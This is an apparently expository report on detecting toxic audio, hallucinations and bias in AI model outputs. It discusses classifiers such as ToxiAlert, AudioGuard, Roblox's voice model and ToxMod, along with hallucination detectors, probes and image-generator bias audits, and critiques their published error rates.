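Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. ToxiAlert leads Gemini, the strongest baseline, by 12.1 points, a relative gain of 21.1%. The new design seems less important given the results in the last column, where DeToxy's simpler classifier, trained on the same clips, came within a percentage point of ToxiAlert at telling toxic clips from safe ones. Much of the lead over Gemini and GPT-4o therefore probably comes from training on this dataset's labels, which the general-purpose models had not seen.

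ToxiAlert did best on clips in which only the tone was toxic, correctly classifying 92% of the sarcastic ones and 98% of both the horror and sexual ones. Most of these clips were synthetic, so the high scores may not carry over to real voices. If the test set has the same mix of clips as the whole dataset, ToxiAlert's overall scores imply that it got only about half of the other horror and sexual clips right, and less than a third of the other sarcastic ones. It also identified just 39% of clips containing discrimination, a category in which the words are always toxic, so it would need a good text filter beside it.

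The dataset's definition of toxicity also limits its use for moderation. Every clip labelled toxic for its tone alone is sarcastic, frightening or sexual, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a filter recognises a threat spoken in harmless words. Few platforms forbid sarcasm or ghost stories, and a game that flagged every sarcastic "nice shot" would send its reviewers too many false alarms.

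Ba and colleagues also tested a version of ToxiAlert on DeToxy's recordings without further training. It caught 81% of toxic clips, compared with 49% for GPT-4o Audio, but the published scores imply that it also flagged about 36% of safe clips, compared with 10% for GPT-4o Audio. Some of the safe clips ToxiAlert flagged may have had a toxic tone that DeToxy's word-based labels don't capture, but such a high rate would make the classifier very hard to use.

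### Combining words, voices and other sounds

AudioGuard, by Kang and colleagues, scores the transcript for harms such as fraud and harassment. Its direct classifier scores the sound for children's voices, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and noises such as gunfire and screams. Operators write rules that combine the scores. For example, a rule might block a clip that scores at least 0.5 for both a child's voice and sexual content. The same words in an adult's voice, scoring 0.1 for a child's voice and 0.7 for sexual content, would not break this rule.

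Such a rule would fail on the skunk meme, but it works here because a child's voice never makes sexual content more acceptable.

On clips that combined a particular voice with particular content, AudioGuard got both right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for Gemini 3. Nearly all of this gap came from identifying the voice. On the words alone, AudioGuard's text filter scored 93.6% and Gemini 93.4%. The test required models to name celebrities from their voices, which some developers prevent. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify people by voice. Similar training may partly explain the low score of GPT-Audio, another OpenAI model.

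AudioGuard's advantage was smaller on sounds without speech, where it got 88% right and Gemini got 75%. These results are rough because some of the published figures conflict. On one set of clips, AudioGuard reportedly got both the voice and the words right 89% of the time, but the voice alone only 79% of the time. The benchmark is also a poor measure of how often transcripts are enough, because the team left out unsafe clips that ordinary transcript filters could catch.

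### Roblox's published error rates

Roblox has released three versions of its direct voice classifier for anyone to use, and it publishes their recall at a false positive rate of 1%. This is more informative than recall alone, such as the 90% average for audio in Omni-UBench, which came with no limit on false positives. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) reports that recall on English rose from 30.9% in the first version to 59.1% in the second. The third version, released in June 2026, reached 67.9%.

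Roblox also reported an average precision of 94.5% for the first version of its model, although that version missed more than two thirds of abusive speech at a strict threshold. Average precision averages precision over the whole range of thresholds and depends on the share of abusive clips in the test, so a model can score well on it and still miss most abuse at a particular threshold.

For the third version, Roblox used about 250,000 hours of speech labelled by machines and 29,000 hours labelled by people. That version's recall averages 61% when languages are weighted by their use in Roblox voice chat, but it varies widely between languages. The first two columns of figures below come from Roblox, and the last is the share of abusive clips in each test set, calculated from them.

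| Language | Recall | Precision | Implied share of abusive clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% | 20% |
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% | 3% |
| Spanish | 59.7% | 68.7% | 4% |
| Russian | 37.7% | 88.8% | 17% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% | 11% |
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% | 6% |

Precision rises with the share of clips that are abusive, so it can't be compared between languages here. If 3% of the Polish clips had been abusive, as in English, precision in Polish would have been about 71%. Recall doesn't depend on that share, so it can be compared. The classifier misses about 70% of abusive clips in Arabic and Czech.

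Roblox reports a 14% relative improvement in recall across the eight languages that the second version supported. Yet its earlier figures for that version are higher than the new ones in all of them except English. In German, for example, reported recall fell from 74.1% to 67.4%. This does not prove that the classifier got worse, because the test sets may have changed. But an average weighted by use can rise because of English alone, so operators with many German or French users should compare both versions on their own recordings.

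Roblox also says that abuse reports in the United States fell by more than 50% per hour of speech after it launched the first version and began notifying offenders, although other changes on the platform could have contributed to the drop.

### ToxMod in Call of Duty

Activision, which publishes the Call of Duty games, has used ToxMod since 2023. After the first stage selects a conversation, ToxMod analyses its words, tone and context. PC Gamer's *Call of Duty enlists AI to eavesdrop on voice chat* quotes Modulate as explaining that ToxMod treats a racial slur as more serious if it clearly offends others in the chat than if the speaker seems to be reclaiming it. ToxMod may also treat some offences as more serious if a speaker sounds like a child. It sends likely violations to Activision for review.

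The companies mostly publish results for players instead of error rates:

- NYU Stern's *Hearing the Problem* (2025) relays their finding that the number of players exposed to severe toxic voice chat fell by about 50% between late August and October 2023.
- A case study by Modulate (2024) gives a 25% drop in exposure to toxicity in two of the games.
- Kicevski (2026), in *Call of Duty Reports About 40% Less Harmful Voice Chat Exposure*, describes a report by Activision that compares six months of recent play with similar periods in an earlier game. It also found about 50% fewer offenders.

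The first two figures may differ because one covers only severe cases. None of the three measures how much abuse ToxMod misses or how many players it wrongly flags. The companies probably measured exposure with ToxMod itself, in which case abuse it missed would not have counted. The last comparison also involves different games, whose players may behave differently.

Activision's enforcement totals also don't show how accurately its filters detect abuse in speech. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reports more than 8 million warnings and 8.3 million penalties, but these cover text chat and usernames as well as voice, and a filter with many false alarms would produce high totals too.

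It is hard to estimate ToxMod's recall, the share of toxicity it detects, from player reports. Modulate found that only about 23% of reports contained evidence Activision could act on, and that ToxMod detected far more toxicity than players reported. Activision would need people to listen to a random sample of conversations, including those ToxMod did not select.

### Live voice assistants

OpenAI's first safeguards for spoken conversations with GPT-4o included running its existing text moderation classifier on transcripts of the audio, according to Maginative.

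Newer assistants can listen and speak at the same time, so a filter can't wait for each side to finish. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation. If they detect possibly unsafe content, the system can interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support on screen. In more serious cases it can end the call.

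OpenAI publishes safety scores for the assistant's answers, but no recall or false positive rate for these checks. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on difficult requests from real users about illegal activities, compared with 0.74 for the previous voice model. It scored 0.82 on conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for the previous model, but this difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI transcribed the users' recordings before generating the answers for these tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the assistant responds to a frightened or threatening voice.

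## How are hallucinations detected?

Unlike the filters described so far, a hallucination detector needs evidence to check the output against, because a caption such as "A dog is lying on the sand" may be correct for one photograph and false for another.

A detector can check a model's answer against the input or against facts about the outside world. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a test of models that answer questions about audio. Suppose a user plays a recording of a Beethoven piano sonata. If the model mentions a violin, it contradicts the input, and a detector needs the recording to catch the mistake. If the model says that Beethoven was born in Vienna, the detector needs outside information about his life. Such mistakes are still common. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent Google model, had a hallucination rate of 36.5% on the benchmark's deliberately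 difficult questions.

Some statements are unsupported even though they contradict nothing. For example, a caption might say that a man photographed in a suit is on his way to work. Many definitions count this as a hallucination even if it is true, because nothing in the picture shows where he is going.

Claim checks and object checks compare the model's output with evidence. Methods that use repeated answers or probes look for signs that the model is uncertain or likely to be wrong. These methods need no outside evidence once set up, but they tend to miss confident mistakes.

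### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so many detectors split it into claims and compare each one with evidence. The sentence "Two children in red coats are feeding ducks beside a frozen lake" contains at least four claims: there are two children, their coats are red, they are feeding ducks, and the lake is frozen. If the evidence is a picture, a detector can check each claim with a vision-language model. If it is a document, the detector can test whether some passage implies the claim. For a claim about the world, the detector has to search for a reliable source first, and the search may fail or return a page that is wrong.

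Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, built a claim checker for images, video and audio:

1. GPT-4.1 splits the text into claims, an average of 4.2 for a description of an image.
2. Specialised models check each claim. For images, an object detector looks for the things named, and three vision-language models judge colours, positions and events. For video and audio, three models that accept that type of content judge every claim.
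3. The system takes a majority vote, and GPT-5.2 reviews the votes and the evidence before giving a final verdict with a reason.

The system can also check generated media. In that case the claims come from the user's prompt, and the models check whether the picture, video or sound matches them.

Three annotators labelled the claims in the team's 10,000-sample test. The table shows the results for descriptions of each type of input, with the false positive rate calculated from the published recall on correct claims.

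| Input described | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 85% | 81% | 17% |
| Video | 79% | 75% | 23% |
| Audio | 76% | 72% | 27% |

The published precision, recall and accuracy are slightly inconsistent with one another, so these figures are approximate. They also probably overstate performance, because the team dropped the 24% of samples on which the annotators disagreed.

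A false positive rate of 17% per claim is a serious problem for whole answers. If errors are independent, a description with four correct claims has about a 53% chance of at least one false alarm.

Splitting the text into claims clearly helped. Without it, the score on image descriptions, which averages the F1 for hallucinated claims and the F1 for correct ones, fell by 7.9 points. OmniHallu scored 83.0% on these descriptions, compared with 78.9% for an earlier claim checker using GPT-4.1. But when Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.1 in OmniHallu's final step, its score dropped to 78.4%. Its lead on images therefore comes from the stronger model rather than the rest of the design. On video and audio, OmniHallu kept a lead of one to two points over models that checked the claims by themselves.

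The checker's mistakes depended on the type of input. With images, it mostly missed small or partly hidden objects. With video, it often got the order of events wrong, and with audio it had trouble separating overlapping sounds. A majority vote does not help when all three models have the same weakness.

### Checking objects: CHAIR and POPE

Early research on image captions concentrated on one type of claim, that an object is present. CHAIR, which Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the objects that a caption names with a list of the objects that people have marked in the picture:

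CHAIR = named objects that are absent ÷ all named objects

If a caption names a dog, a ball, a bench, a tree and a kite, and the image contains all of them except the kite, the caption's CHAIR score is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. A lower score is better, but a model can lower its score by naming only the most obvious objects. CHAIR also doesn't measure errors in colour, number or action.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied CHAIR to captions that six models wrote for 5,000 photographs. Its figures imply that between 15% and 26% of the objects named were absent from the photographs, with Google's small Gemma 4 model doing best. CHAIR makes some mistakes because it matches words without regard to context. For example, it counted "orange" as the fruit when captions were describing a colour, so the team removed that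 word.

POPE, which Yifan Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the matching problem by asking yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half of the questions are about absent objects, so a model that always answers "yes" is right 50% of the time, but its F1 is a respectable-looking 67% even though it may not have used the picture. In *HALP* by Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), eight vision-language models hallucinated on 6% to 11% of questions about objects, drawn from POPE and other benchmarks.

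Neither POPE nor CHAIR can act as a live filter, because POPE measures how a model answers prepared questions and CHAIR needs a list of what is in the picture. An operator can replace the list with an object detector, as OmniHallu does, but the detector may miss a small kite and cause a correct caption that mentions it to be flagged.

### Asking the same question several times

If a model is guessing, it may give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy measures this variation after grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a simple version:

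1. The model answers the same question K times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second language model compares the answers in pairs, and puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other.
3. The share of answers in group k is its probability, p_k.
4. The semantic entropy is H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, added up over all groups.

Suppose a user asks a model ten times who made the car in a photograph, and it answers Toyota seven times, Honda twice and Ford once. The entropy of these answers is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers would give 0, even if they were all wrong.

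*OpenHalDet* (2026) describes a version that weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. This uses more information than counting answers, but requires access to those probabilities.

Correct answers can also produce high entropy. "A brown dog" implies "a dog" but not the reverse, so the two answers fall into different groups even though both may be right. The method therefore suits short factual questions better than requests to describe a scene.

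Researchers have tried to improve the method. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) use the raw numbers that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the gaps between these numbers, but they argue that the size of the numbers also carries information about uncertainty. For questions about pictures, *HEDGE* (2025) compares the entropy for the original image with the entropy for an altered copy, which helps show how much the answers depend on the image.

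Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used a simpler form of this idea in *Careless Whisper* to find invented text in transcripts from OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper. They ran 13,140 short recordings through the model in April 2023 and again in May, then looked for recordings where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than a human transcript. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented passages in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true share was probably higher, because the method misses any passage that Whisper invented identically both times.

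### Invented passages in transcripts

The Whisper study used recorded interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and with a control group. Whisper usually transcribed the real words well, then added sentences that nobody had spoken. It added "Thank you for watching!" after a sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince, and a sentence mentioning a "blood-soaked stroller" after one about calling the fire department to rescue a man and a cat. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinations harmful, because they described violence, made up facts about people or falsely implied some authority. A moderation system that filters transcripts could flag a speaker for a harmful sentence that Whisper invented.

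Invented passages were more common in recordings with long stretches without speech. Later experiments tested this with clips that contain no speech. Hallucinations are easy to identify in these clips because, as *Calm-Whisper* (2025) explains, the correct transcript is empty, so any text is a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which the large-v3 version of Whisper wrote text for 40.3% of such clips. On the clips used in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), the rate was 86.9%, and adjusting the model's internal activations reduced it to 27.3%.

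Newer speech recognisers have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three of them produced text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files, while a model trained to recognise uncertain audio did so for 4.5%. Hallucination is far rarer on ordinary speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports rates for six recent models of 0.007% to 0.014% on English and 0.3% to 1.8% on speech that switches between languages. These experiments define hallucination differently, but the gap between noise and clear English is too large for definitions to explain. An operator could avoid many invented transcripts by removing clips without speech before transcription.

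Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, is a poor detector of hallucinations. As Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, it adds up the substituted, inserted and missing words and divides by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says 100 words, a transcript with six small errors has a rate of 6%, and so does a perfect transcript followed by an invented six-word threat. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), which covers 20 speech models, also concludes that low word error rates can hide dangerous hallucinations.

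Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) built *HALAS*, a dataset of earnings call recordings, to test hallucination detectors on real speech. They picked clips on which seven speech recognisers disagreed, and paid annotators to mark transcribed words that had no basis in the audio. The recognisers hallucinated on 21% to 44% of the 3,611 clips. Because the team chose difficult clips, these rates do not show how often the models hallucinate in normal use.

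The hallucinations were often short and repetitive. On average, each model's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations, and "thank you" and "okay" were among the most common across models. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple detector that looks for such phrases on transcripts from Whisper large-v3. Its AUROC was only 0.54, where guessing gets 0.5. People also say "thank you" on earnings calls, so the detector, like a list of banned words, flags legitimate uses too.

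The same team trained a classifier on several text measures. Its F1 was 62.8% when it could compare Whisper's output with a correct human transcript, but 37.7% without one. The F1 of Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, fell from 58.7% to 32.8% without the transcript. In live use there is no correct transcript, so detectors need other evidence.

### Reading the model's internal activations

As a model processes an input, each of its layers produces a vector, called an activation, for every token. Activations may contain signs of an error that do not appear in the text, and a probe is a small classifier used to detect them. The simplest probe scores an activation with the same formula as the image classifier described earlier. Developers usually record activations from many answers, label each answer as correct or hallucinated, and adjust the probe's weights to fit the labels. *Cross-Layer Attention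 Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) also describes probes that need no labels.

Kogilathota and colleagues tested whether a probe can predict a hallucination before the model has written anything. They gave 10,000 questions about images to eight vision-language models and had GPT-4 label the answers. Its labels matched the consensus of human annotators on 97% of a sample. They trained the probes, which are small neural networks, on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. For seven of the eight models, a probe on the last token of the question had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.94. A probe that used only the image encoder's output averaged 0.69, so most of the signal appears after the model has combined the image with the question.

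Part of this success may come from recognising the types of question that often lead to hallucinations. The models hallucinated on 47% of questions about time and video but only 7% of those about the attributes of objects, so a probe could do fairly well by learning that difference. Within each of the eight subject areas, the average AUROC was lower than the overall average of 0.87. It was 0.86 for attributes, 0.69 for knowledge and identity, and 0.46 for time and video, which is slightly worse than guessing.

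A probe may also fail on content unlike its training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports experiments with text models that answered questions from documents. Simple probes often did as well as more complicated detectors on familiar data, but both performed close to chance on other datasets, even when the questions had a similar structure.

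Chen and colleagues found that a shortcut, the position of a word in the caption, may explain some of these failures. They compared a detector that uses only this position with five methods that calculate a score from a model's internals, such as how much attention it gives the image while writing a word. Models tend to mention obvious objects first and uncertain ones later, so position is a good predictor of hallucination. The position-only detector had an average AUROC of 0.80 across six models, compared with 0.81 for the best of the five methods.

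The team tested whether the methods rely on where an object's name appears in the description by deleting the sentences before it or replacing them with uninformative text of similar length. For the 2023 model LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93% of the drop in one attention-based method's scores and 98% in the other's. Replacing the photograph with a grey rectangle hardly affected the performance of these two methods. Guard models that flag blank images have a similar fault. When the team asked the model to describe the smallest objects first, both methods did little better than chance.

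Internal signals can still be useful when combined. A classifier that used all the methods had an AUROC of 0.89 for LLaVA, compared with 0.83 for position alone. For audio, *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) presents a detector that tests grounding more directly by checking whether the sound the model attended to supports the words it wrote.

Probes are also the most promising method for transcripts. Whisper's own confidence measures detected hallucinations poorly on HALAS, with an F1 of 23.6%. Jasiński and colleagues trained a network to detect them from the activations for a whole transcript. This probe had an F1 of 62.1% on the test recordings, almost the same as the text classifier that needed a correct transcript. The paper also gives 65.5%, which matches the probe's results on training data split into parts. Combining the two detectors raised F1 to 68.3%, but the combination also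 needs a correct transcript. In a comparison of the probe, the text classifier and a language model, 12% of hallucinations were missed by all three. Nearly all of these were single short words such as "was".

The published figures imply that the probe flagged about 9% of correct transcripts. At that rate, if only 1% of transcripts contained a hallucination, as in the early Whisper study, about 7% of those it flagged would contain one. The probe would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary recordings, since HALAS consists of difficult ones, but its 58% precision on HALAS may not carry over.

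### Comparing methods on the same answers

Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare, but *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested several types of detector on the same 9,000 answers. Six vision-language models each answered 1,500 questions about images, half of them AI-generated, and the detectors had to mark the hallucinated words. The first results column in the table averages five of the models. The study withheld labels for the sixth, Qwen3.5-4B, to test detectors on a model they were not trained on.

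| Detector | Average F1, five models | F1, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave each word | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Best probes, trained separately for each model | 57.8% | – |
| Probe trained on LLaVA and adapted without new labels | – | 47.8% |
| OmniDetect, a vision-language model trained for the task | 70.1% | 64.5% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, given only instructions | 70.5% | 65.8% |

Checking the answer with another model that has access to the image worked best. Low probability is a weak sign of hallucination because a word can have a low probability for many harmless reasons, such as when "sofa" and "couch" would both fit. Probes did better than low probability, but they either needed labelled answers from each model or lost accuracy when adapted to a new one.

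GPT-6.1-sol's score may be somewhat too high, because the same model helped label the data, along with Claude Opus 5 and human reviewers. If the detector's precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 70% means that three in ten of its flags are false alarms and that it misses three in ten hallucinated words. Both GPT-6.1-sol and OmniDetect did best on LLaVA, the oldest model, whose answers contained the most errors.

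AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when hallucinations are rare. The probe adapted to Qwen3.5-4B had an AUROC of 0.91 but an F1 of 47.8%, because only 7% of the words were hallucinated and even a modest false positive rate produced many false alarms.

Some of the remaining errors occur because it is hard to decide exactly which words are wrong. OmniDetect's F1 rose only to 74.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it the correct answer to each question. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* by Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) reports a similar result from a competition in which 27 teams tried to mark hallucinated passages in four languages. The best average overlap with human markings was 0.51. If a detector and the annotators each mark 30 characters and agree on 20, for example, they mark 40 different characters in total, so the overlap is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5.

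### Which detectors can run as live filters?

Probes are the easiest to run live, provided the operator has access to the model's activations. In Kogilathota and colleagues' tests, a probe took 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time needed to generate a 100-token answer. The system can therefore use a probe to assess a question before the user sees any text, and can then decline to answer, ask for clarification or pass the question to a stronger model. However, a probe run this early cannot identify which part of the answer will be wrong.

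The table compares this with the other methods.

| Method | Extra work per answer | Access to the model | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | 5–8 calls to large models | None | The checker overlooks a small detail that is really there |
| Object checking | One run of an object detector | None | The detector misses an object or misreads an ambiguous word |
| Ten repeated answers | Nine more answers and up to 90 tests of whether one implies another | Repeated sampling | Correct answers differ in detail |
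| Probe | One small classifier | Internal activations | The question resembles others that the model got wrong |

Claim checking with OmniHallu takes about 15 seconds and costs about $0.12 per answer. To reduce both, Yang and colleagues trained a small model to judge the easy claims and send only uncertain ones to the full system. It sent on about a third of the samples, which cut the time to 6 seconds and the cost to $0.05. That delay may be acceptable for a written report, but in a spoken conversation the user would either have to wait or hear the mistake before it was caught.

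Companies that use another developer's model through an online service usually cannot read its activations, so they rely on comparing repeated answers or on an external checker. Either method can run after the answer appears and mark doubtful statements for the user to verify. With false positive rates like OmniHallu's, marking statements is more practical than automatically blocking answers, which would withhold about half of the correct image descriptions that contain four claims.

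## Can bias in a model's output be detected automatically?

A filter can detect output bias when a single text or picture states a stereotype, such as the sentence "women are too emotional to be surgeons". Two other kinds of bias appear only when somebody compares outputs:

- A pair of outputs can differ when only the group changes. For example, a model might suggest a salary of $82,000 for a nurse whose application includes a man's photograph, and $78,000 for the same application with a woman's.
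- A pattern can run through many outputs, as with the image generator that nearly always draws surgeons as men.

A filter that examines one output at a time can't detect skewed representation or unequal treatment, because the same output could come from a biased or an unbiased model. For example, an image generator that shows equal numbers of male and female surgeons still produces pictures of male surgeons. A filter that flags those pictures would flag half of that generator's output, while one that passes them would pass nearly everything from a generator that draws almost only men. Likewise, $78,000 is a plausible salary for a female nurse, and that answer alone doesn't show whether the model would have suggested more for a man.

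### Stereotypes stated in a single output

Developers build stereotype classifiers much as they build other filters, by training a model on labelled examples. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) trained one to detect sexism in text, images and synthetic speech. On 1,025 texts, about half of them sexist, it had an F1 score of 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4.1. Llama Guard 4 scored 44.3%, probably because its taxonomy covers hate speech but not sexism in general.

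The published figures imply that the classifier caught 97% of the sexist texts and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. At those rates, if 1% of a model's answers were sexist, about one in eight flagged answers would actually be sexist. On images, the classifier's F1 was 86.8%, but it wrongly flagged about 28% of the acceptable images.

These scores also partly measure agreement with another model, because the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel the data after finding that many of the original labels in its source datasets relied on keywords. The team checked samples of the new labels. They differed from the originals in about a fifth of cases across four categories of harm, mostly where Gemini labeled texts acceptable that the datasets had marked as violations. The classifier's remaining mistakes on memes included wrongly flagging satire and missing memes that relied on an unstated stereotype.

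Some researchers use a general-purpose language model as the judge. *FairI Tales* (2025), a study of stereotypes about Indian identities, did this for answers from 14 models and reports that people agreed with the judge on more than 90% of a sample. But the judge checked whether each answer linked a group with a stereotype the researchers already expected, so this method would miss unfamiliar ones.

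Because stereotype classifiers raise many false alarms, they are better suited to advising users than to blocking text. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) describes a tool that writes fictional user profiles and uses a classifier to label stereotypes in each sentence, with a confidence score. The user then decides whether to change anything.

### Changing only the face in a photograph

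To test for unequal treatment, a tester gives a model two inputs that differ only in the group they name or show. Photographs make this difficult, because a picture of a different person usually has different clothes and a different background too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, got around the problem by editing faces:

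1. They chose 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations, such as nurse, cook and chief executive.
2. An image editor made ten versions of each photograph. It changed the face to show a man or a woman from one of five racial groups, and kept the clothes, pose and background.
3. Vision-language models compared two versions of the same photograph. They had to choose who appeared to earn more, who appeared more educated, or whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching.
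4. The team showed each pair twice, in opposite orders, and kept the result only if the model chose the same person both times.

The table shows how often the favoured group won, averaged over all pairs of groups and calculated from the paper's figures. A model that chose at random would score about 56%, because one group in each pair would win more often by chance.

| Model | Earns more | More educated | More comfortable to approach |
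|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as more comfortable to approach. In the income comparisons, they often chose white men and usually did not choose Black women. The team discarded 19% of comparisons, mainly because models refused to answer, so the results cover only the questions the models answered.

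A forced choice measures how consistent a preference is, but not how large. If a model always estimates that one person earns a dollar more than the other, it will choose that person every time. So the team also asked models to recommend a salary based on a portrait and a short biography, pairing every portrait in an occupation with the same 50 biographies. Changing only the portrait could still change the recommended salary, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the occupation. Racial gaps were largest for chief executives.

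The gender differences in Gemini's salary guesses were about twice as large on an earlier benchmark of ordinary photographs as on the edited ones, probably in part because clothes and settings weren't controlled. However, the editing may also change a person's expression or how old they look. With only 48 original photographs, the results may not hold for other occupations or styles of picture.

An operator could run a paired test on live requests by repeating each one with a different demographic group, but this would at least double the cost. It would also raise false alarms, because a model's answers vary even when the request is identical. *Strike a POSE* (2026), which tests image generators, measures this variation by comparing two independently generated pictures of people of the same gender. A difference between pictures of a man and a woman counts as evidence of bias only if it is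 larger than this variation.

In the paper's example pairs, the man is working while the woman poses or smiles at the camera, even when both are vets or receptionists. Counting men and women would miss this bias.

### Counting people across many images

Auditors look for patterns of bias by repeatedly giving an image generator a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", and counting who appears. Early audits of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, found large gaps in representation. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* cites a 2023 Bloomberg analysis in which women appeared in 7% of the images of doctors, although 39% of American doctors were women.

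Later versions of Stable Diffusion did not improve steadily. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 2,000 images of 20 occupations with each of four versions. The share of men was 77% in the two oldest, rose to 81% in the third and fell to 70% in the newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Even the newest version was worse for some jobs, such as pilots, where men appeared in 98% of its images, compared with 80–88% for the earlier versions.

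More recent generators don't all favour men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used two commercial models to make 400 images for each of four prompts. The table gives the percentage of images that showed men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

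GPT's results show how much an audit can depend on the wording of its prompts. An auditor who used only "a human being" would conclude that the model draws almost only men, while one who used only "someone" would conclude that it favours women. Gupta and Brown also report that results varied between prompts, but they had only 20 images for each wording, so chance alone could account for much of the variation.

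An overall share can hide stereotypes too, because a generator that drew only men as engineers and only women as nurses might still show equal numbers of each. To detect this, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) also reports how often 20 pictures from the same prompt included more than one gender. For prompts about one person, men made up 79% of the people drawn, down from 86% for the older DALL·E 3. But only 46% of the prompts produced both men and women. For the rest, all 20 pictures showed the same gender.

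Auditors usually use software to label the people in the pictures, and its mistakes affect the results. Gupta and Brown used a classifier that labels faces only as male or female and varies in accuracy with skin tone. They checked 50 images by hand and agreed with it on 48. Balestri measured skin colour directly and found darker skin in Gemini's pictures, most of which showed women. However, the women often wore blush, which makes skin measure as darker, so part of the difference may come from make-up.

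An audit of a model may not apply to the product that people use. In Balestri's test, more than 95% of the people in each model's pictures appeared white. In OpenAI's own tests of its earlier GPT-4o generator, the share was 67% for prompts about one person. The prompts and models were different, but Balestri also used the developers' interfaces, whereas a chat product may add details to a request before generating an image, as *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) explains.

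Audits have also become larger and less dependent on the auditor's choice of prompts. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 27 image generators and 51,300 pictures. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) presents a method that searches for prompts that produce skewed results. In the resulting images, a person playing music was usually a man, while adding "pink" or reading to the scene made the person more likely to be a woman.

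OpenAI now publishes less about this. Its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give rates of policy violations but no shares by gender or race.

### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor generates 100 pictures of an occupation, and 90 of them show men. The figures are invented. The auditor has chosen 60% as the reference, because that is the share of men who do the job nationally. If the generator really drew men 60% of the time, the result would still vary by chance between batches of 100, with a standard error of:

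√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The gap is 30 points, which is about six standard errors. Chance would produce so many men in fewer than one batch in a billion. Labelling mistakes are not a good explanation either, because if the classifier mislabelled 4% of the men and 4% of the women, the true number of men would be about 93.

The auditor can therefore be confident that the generator does not produce 60% men for this prompt. Whether it is biased depends on whether 60% is the right reference.

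| Reference | Share of men | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points | 8.0 |
| National workforce | 60% | 30 points | 6.1 |
| Workforce in the user's own region | 85% | 5 points | 1.4 |

Chance could easily explain the gap between the measured share and the regional figure. More pictures would make that share more precise, but would not determine which row to compare it with.

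No single picture breaks a rule, so the developer would have to correct the imbalance by changing the model or the prompts that reach it.

### Which reference should an audit use?

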